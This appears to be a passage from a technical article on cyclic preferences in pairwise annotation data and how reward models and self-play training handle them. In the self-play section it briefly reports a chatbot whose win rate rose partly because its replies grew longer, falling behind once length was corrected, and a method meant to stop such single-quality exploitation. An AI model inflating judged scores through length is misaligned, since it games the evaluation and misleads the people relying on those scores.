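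Researchers disagree about what to do with the cyclic part. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, treats it as the error that causes every difficulty in ranking from pairs, and recommends methods that ignore it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may not be error, since even one person who uses several criteria can have cyclic preferences. Dropping the cyclic part removes noise if the annotator was careless, but it removes part of the preference if the preference is cyclic. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) keeps both the transitive and cyclic parts by adding a cyclic term to the Bradley-Terry model.

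### Ties, partial orders and asking again

A project doesn't always need a complete order. If three replies form a cycle, it can report them as tied and still rank them as a group against the others. For example, an annotator might compare every pair of five replies and give answers that all fit the order A, B, C, D, E except one. If the exception is that C beats A, the result is A, B and C tied, then D, then E. But this rule works badly if the exception is that E beats A. All five replies then form a cycle and tie, so the project loses the order that the other nine answers agree on.

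The project could keep more information with a partial order by accepting only the answers that aren't part of any three-option cycle. This ranks B above C above D and leaves A and E unplaced.

The easiest way to rank the options in a cycle is to ask the annotator again about the pair that is in the most cycles. A choice of x over y is in one cycle for each other option that lost to y and beat x. The choice of E over A is in three cycles, six other choices are in one each, and the remaining three are in none. If E over A was a slip and the error rate is 10%, the annotator has a 90% chance of picking A when asked again. If the second answer differs from the first, a third can break the tie.

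The annotator may also say that A and E are equally good. Counting a tie as half a win for each gives A 3.5 wins, B 3, C 2, D 1 and E 0.5, so the order is ABCDE. Butler and Whelan say that half-wins can work well for estimating scores. They also describe a 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that predicts how often ties will happen and makes them most likely between equally strong options.

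If the annotator picks E again, a random slip is less likely, and the next step is to show A, E and one of the middle replies together. If the cycle persists, the preference may really be cyclic, and the project has to report the cycle or choose between the replies on other grounds, such as cost. If the annotator's order seems to change over time, it is better to repeat all ten pairs in one sitting and make a separate ranking for each occasion.

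Asking again only about the pairs in cycles misses mistakes between replies that are next to each other in the ranking, since a mistake like that doesn't create a cycle on its own. It also makes annotators look more consistent than they are, so the project should keep the original answers for estimating error rates and counting cycles.

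## Cyclic choices in reward-model training data

A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it can't reproduce a cycle. The effect of leaving a cycle in the training data depends on the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. When the annotator picks reply w over reply l, the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −log p(w,l) = log(1 + exp(−[s(w) − s(l)]))

This is close to zero if the winner has a much higher score, log 2 (about 0.69) if the scores are equal, and larger if the loser has the higher score. Suppose the annotator picks A over B, B over C and C over A:

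| Answer | Loss with scores 2, 1, 0 | Loss with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| C over A | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Total | 2.75 | 2.08 |

The score differences around a cycle add up to zero, so fitting one choice better means fitting another worse. The loss rises faster for the choice that fits worse than it falls for the one that fits better, so the total loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. If A, B and C start with scores of 2, 1 and 0, training would lower A's score, raise C's and leave B's unchanged.

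The Bradley-Terry loss is also the same for a cycle as for three ties, whatever the scores, if each tie counts as half a win for both replies. Replacing a tie with a win changes the loss by half the difference between the two replies' scores, and these changes sum to zero around the cycle.

Equal scores are right if the annotator found the three replies about equally good and guessed. If the annotator has a firm order and made one mistake, equal scores lose that order. If the preference really is cyclic, equal scores are the best fit possible with one score per reply, but they predict a 50% chance for choices the annotator might make 90% of the time.

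A cycle pulls the scores towards equality less strongly when there are other data. If the annotator judges the same replies in three rounds, giving the order A, B, C twice and the cycle once, the best-fitting scores are about 1.15, 0 and −1.15. A reward model computes its scores from the text, so training on other prompts also affects them.

### Ways of cleaning a cycle

A developer who believes that C over A was a mistake can reverse it, drop it, give it less weight or turn it into a tie. The table shows what the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would then predict if it had no other data:

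| Treatment | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cycle in | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Turn all three answers into ties | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give C over A half weight | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| Turn only C over A into a tie | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Drop C over A | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 100% |
| Reverse C over A | towards 100% | towards 100% | towards 100% |

Dropping the answer has nearly the same effect as reversing it, because the other two answers still train the model to score A confidently above C, even though the annotator chose C over A. Using half weight or a single tie is more cautious than dropping it.

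All four treatments require the developer to decide which answer is wrong, but a single cycle provides no evidence for that decision. Dropping all three answers avoids the decision, and the scores then depend on other prompts. In larger sets, Slater's method can suggest which answers to reverse.

### Filtering the training data of a judge

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on training data for a language-model judge. Their annotator, another language model called Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 chatbots' replies to each question, two at a time. It saw every pair in both orders, and they recorded a tie if its choice depended on the order.

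The filter has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair, or arrows both ways for a tie.
2. Find the groups in which the arrows lead from every reply to every other. Any cycle lies inside such a group.
3. Within each group, rank the replies by the number of arrows pointing to them. Replies with the same number tie.
4. Keep only the original judgments that agree with the new ranking.

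In a lone cycle of three replies, each reply has one win, so the new ranking is a three-way tie and the filter drops all three judgments. For the five replies where only E over A departs from alphabetical order, the filter drops E over A, but it also drops A over B and D over E because those pairs tie in the new ranking. The method therefore has the same weakness as counting wins.

About 80% of the data survived. Yu and colleagues used it to train a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how many replies were in groups connected by cycles or by a mixture of preferences and ties. These are averages over five sets of questions:

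| Training data | Replies in nontransitive groups |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 59.9% |
| A random 80% of judgments | 60.1% |
| Filtered judgments | 46.7% |

The random control shows that the judge's greater consistency didn't come from having less data. Filtering also helped when Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model instead.

The percentages sound worse than they are, because a single odd choice can put many replies in a group. Choosing E over A, for example, would be enough to put all five replies in one group. With seven replies per question, as in the test, a judge that chose at random in each pair would put more than 80% of replies in such groups.

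It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing cycles. When Qwen2.5-Max's choice depended on the order of the replies, its two judgments contradicted each other, so the filter always removed at least one of them. A control that removed only these contradictions would show whether the rest of the filter helped.

Filtering raised the judge's average agreement with people only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four questions out of 650. Yu and colleagues attribute nontransitive judgments to low-quality data, but they also suggest that cycles can arise when replies have different strengths. In their example, one reply is the most rigorous, another the most vivid and a third the richest in content, and a judge who picks whichever reply is better on two of the three qualities chooses in a cycle. The filter would delete all of these choices, even though each is reasonable.

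### Correcting labels one pair at a time

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned a much larger collection, 40 million comparisons from public data sets. They checked each label against other evidence but didn't search for cycles.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools where necessary. Language models then labeled similar pairs, using the verified pairs as examples. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the results, found the pairs where it disagreed with the verified labels, and collected more pairs like them. They repeated this eight times.

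The second stage was automatic. Liu and colleagues kept a label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise had language models judge the pair again. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels and used it as a further check. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

The cleaning improved benchmark scores. In an early version, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the initial model, but adding cleaned pairs did. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by people. When Liu and colleagues reversed some of the labels they had discarded and added them to the training data, their largest model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably wrong by the benchmarks'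 standards.

The method affects cycles, although none of these results measures them. If a reward model gives each response a single score, labels that all agree with it can't form a cycle. Any cycle in the original labels must therefore include at least one label that disagrees with the reward model. If the annotator's preference was truly cyclic, this check would treat a correct label as suspect.

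### A score that depends on both replies

Some researchers prefer to change the model. The General Preference Model, first published in 2024, gives each reply a list of numbers instead of one score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe how it works. In the simplest version, each reply x has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the strength of preference for x over y is

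v(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping the replies flips the sign of v, as with the v(x,y) used in decision theory. The logistic function turns v into a choice probability. If the second number is 1 for every reply, v is x₁ − y₁ and the model is Bradley-Terry.

To represent a cycle, the model can place three replies at equal distances around a circle:

| Reply | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
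| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For A over B, v = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The result is the same for B over C and for C over A, so the model gives each of these choices a probability of about 70%. Multiplying v by 4 would raise that to 97%.

With enough pairs of numbers, the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences. It also takes little compute to run, because it processes each reply only once. Thirty replies take 30 passes, while a model that processes two replies together would need at least 435.

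Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of cyclic preferences. It predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model was right 50% to 63% of the time. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry model's maximum was 67%, though Zhang and colleagues compare its result to random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues, not annotators, made these cyclic choices, using UltraFeedback, a data set with separate ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They looked for three replies where, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. In each pair, they labeled as preferred the reply with the higher rating on the criterion they had chosen for that pair. The test shows that the model can store a cycle, but not that annotators have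 cyclic preferences or that the model would find them in ordinary data.

The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. With a small Gemma model, it averaged 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With a larger Llama model, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%. These gains are weak evidence that representing cycles is useful, because a single pair of replies can't contain a cycle.

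### Separating the order from the cycle

Suppose a fourth reply, D, beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle. The General Preference Model can't represent these preferences with two numbers per reply. Those numbers place each reply on a circle, where D can beat only replies in the half ahead of it, and three replies that form a cycle can't all fit in one half.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds an ordinary score to solve this problem. In its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the strength of preference is

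v(x,y) = [s(x) − s(y)] + cyclic part

The cyclic part has the same form as before. If D scores 2, the others score 0, and the cyclic part never exceeds 1, then D beats each of the others at least 73% of the time.

Four numbers per reply would also be enough here, since the paper's own example with four numbers works for a cycle of any length. The paper argues that no fixed number is enough for every cycle, but its proof covers only one way of arranging the replies.

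On synthetic data with both a cycle and a dominant reply, the hybrid learned faster and was more accurate than the General Preference Model. These data again came from switching criteria in UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark, the differences were small:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
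| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The two parts of the score don't separate cleanly either. The second part is purely cyclic only if the replies' vectors average zero, as in HodgeRank, where each option's gains and losses cancel. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so some replies had an overall advantage in the second part. The size of the second part therefore can't be used to estimate how cyclic people's preferences are.

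### The limit on any single score

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine what a single score loses. They take the logarithm of the odds for each pair and add the results around three replies:

C = log[p(x,y)/p(y,x)] + log[p(y,z)/p(z,y)] + log[p(z,x)/p(x,z)]

For a Bradley-Terry model, each term of C is a difference between two scores, and these differences cancel around the cycle, so C is always zero. If the annotators choose x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each, C is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. A model that knew the true probabilities would have an average loss of 0.637 per pair, but the best model that gives each response a single score would have a loss of 0.693, however much data it was trained on.

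Dong and colleagues prove that this extra loss has a lower limit, which increases with the square of C. The proof applies to scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the true probabilities. A similar limit applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Like HodgeRank's cyclic part, C can be large even when the choices have a clear order, so an unavoidable loss doesn't prove that the choices contain a cycle.

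A reward model scores replies using only the features it has learned. Two replies with the same features get the same score, which hides any cycle that depends on the difference between them. Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which richer features lose less information but expose more inconsistencies. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often gave the smallest loss. But a model with richer features could in principle give the extra detail no weight and produce the same scores as the simpler model, so richer features shouldn't raise the lowest possible loss. If a richer model does worse, its training is a more likely cause than the features themselves.

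In their theory, each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, so the cycles come only from pooling. But the calculation of C uses only choice probabilities, so it also applies to one annotator whose own probabilities form a cycle.

### Training a chatbot when no reply beats all the others

After training a reward model, developers usually train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The chatbot's policy is the probability that it gives each possible reply. If reply A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that always gives A will usually lose to C, and always giving B or C has the same problem.

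A policy that mixes replies avoids this. If each of the three preferences has a probability of 90%, a policy that gives A, B and C each a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any of them. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium. One always exists, even when no single reply beats all the others.

The best mixture can look odd when the preferences are uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%:

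| Reply | Average win rate against the other two | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 29% |
| B | 40% | 14% |
| C | 45% | 57% |

A does best on average, but most of its advantage comes from beating B, which rarely appears in the equilibrium mixture. A developer would choose A to get the best average, or the mixture to get a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time.

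In practice, developers search for the mixture through self-play. The chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the better ones more likely:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × average score of y against the current policy)

Here η controls the step size. If the policy mostly gives A, the update makes C more common. Once C is common, B does well, and then A again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't cover the final policy, which is usually the one a developer would release. Their method also uses log odds instead of win rates, which would change the mixture above to about 25%, 12% and 64%.

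Their results with trained chatbots are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after three rounds of their method with a small preference model, the chatbot won 48.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, versus 44.2% when they used a Bradley-Terry model. But its replies were also longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower than with the Bradley-Terry model, at 37.7% versus 42.2%.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses self-play that starts with extra weight on the ordinary score and gradually brings in the cyclic part. In its main setting, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round. By the third round, it has 42% of its normal weight and the ordinary score has 158%. After three rounds, the chatbot trained this way scored 1.75 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than one trained with both parts at normal weight throughout. Because the higher-scoring chatbot was trained with less weight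 on the cyclic part, this result is little evidence that it benefited from that part.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) have the chatbot write eight replies at a time and compare each with the other seven. They use three pairs of numbers per reply, calculate each reply's average separately for each pair, and put the averages on the same scale before combining them. This is meant to stop the chatbot from improving on one quality, such as length, at the expense of the rest. They also reduce the weight of any pair that starts to dominate.

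After correction for length, Umer and colleagues' chatbot won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for similar training with a Bradley-Terry reward model. With only one pair of numbers, which is enough to represent a cycle, it won 44.2%. They credit most of the gain to having several dimensions of quality. Their averaging also prevents a perfectly balanced cycle from affecting training. If A, B and C are the only replies in the group, each has one win and one equally large loss, so its average is zero.

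### Deleting trade-offs or learning noise

Cleaning every cycle out of the data may delete real preferences, especially between replies that are good in different ways. But a model that can represent cycles may fit mistakes as readily as real preferences. If an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C accidentally picks C over A, such a model can learn the cycle, and its prediction of C over A will usually be wrong when the annotator answers again.

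Which danger is greater depends on how many of the observed cycles are real. Suppose the annotator makes mistakes on 10% of all pairs and has a cyclic preference for some share of the sets of three replies, with all orders and both cycles equally common:

| Sets with a truly cyclic preference | Cycles seen once that are real | Cycles repeated in a second round that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 62% |
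| 10% | 47% | 90% |

In the first case, cleaning every cycle found in a single round would mostly remove mistakes. In the second, it would delete real preferences almost as often as mistakes, and keeping every cycle would be no better. A second round makes the decision much easier. However, these figures would be too optimistic if some pairs were harder than others or the annotator remembered earlier answers.

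Other records would help to identify the cause of a cycle:

| Information | What it could reveal | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave each answer | The cycle comes from combining several people | Fit separate scores for people or groups |
| Repeated answers to the same pairs | The cycle was a mistake | Use the majority answers and one score per reply |
| When the annotator answered | The annotator's order changed | Fit separate scores for each period |
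| Which criterion decided each answer | The annotator switched criteria between pairs | Fit one score per criterion |

If the same cycle recurs and none of these explanations fits, a model such as the General Preference Model is easier to justify. The developer can fit both this model and a single-score model to the first round of answers, then test whether this model predicts the second round better.

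The criterion is especially useful because it can resolve a cycle without deleting any data. In the example built from UltraFeedback, the honesty ratings put C above A and A above B, while the helpfulness ratings put B above C. Each criterion gives a consistent order, and the cycle appears only when someone combines the answers without their criteria. The developer would still have to decide how much each criterion matters, but could make that decision openly and change it for different users.

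Discussing criteria with annotators may also improve their answers. In the Skywork project, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw a description of the task and what a good reply should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with search and other tools. But annotators can't always say accurately why they preferred a reply, so a developer should check whether the stated criterion predicts their choices on new pairs.
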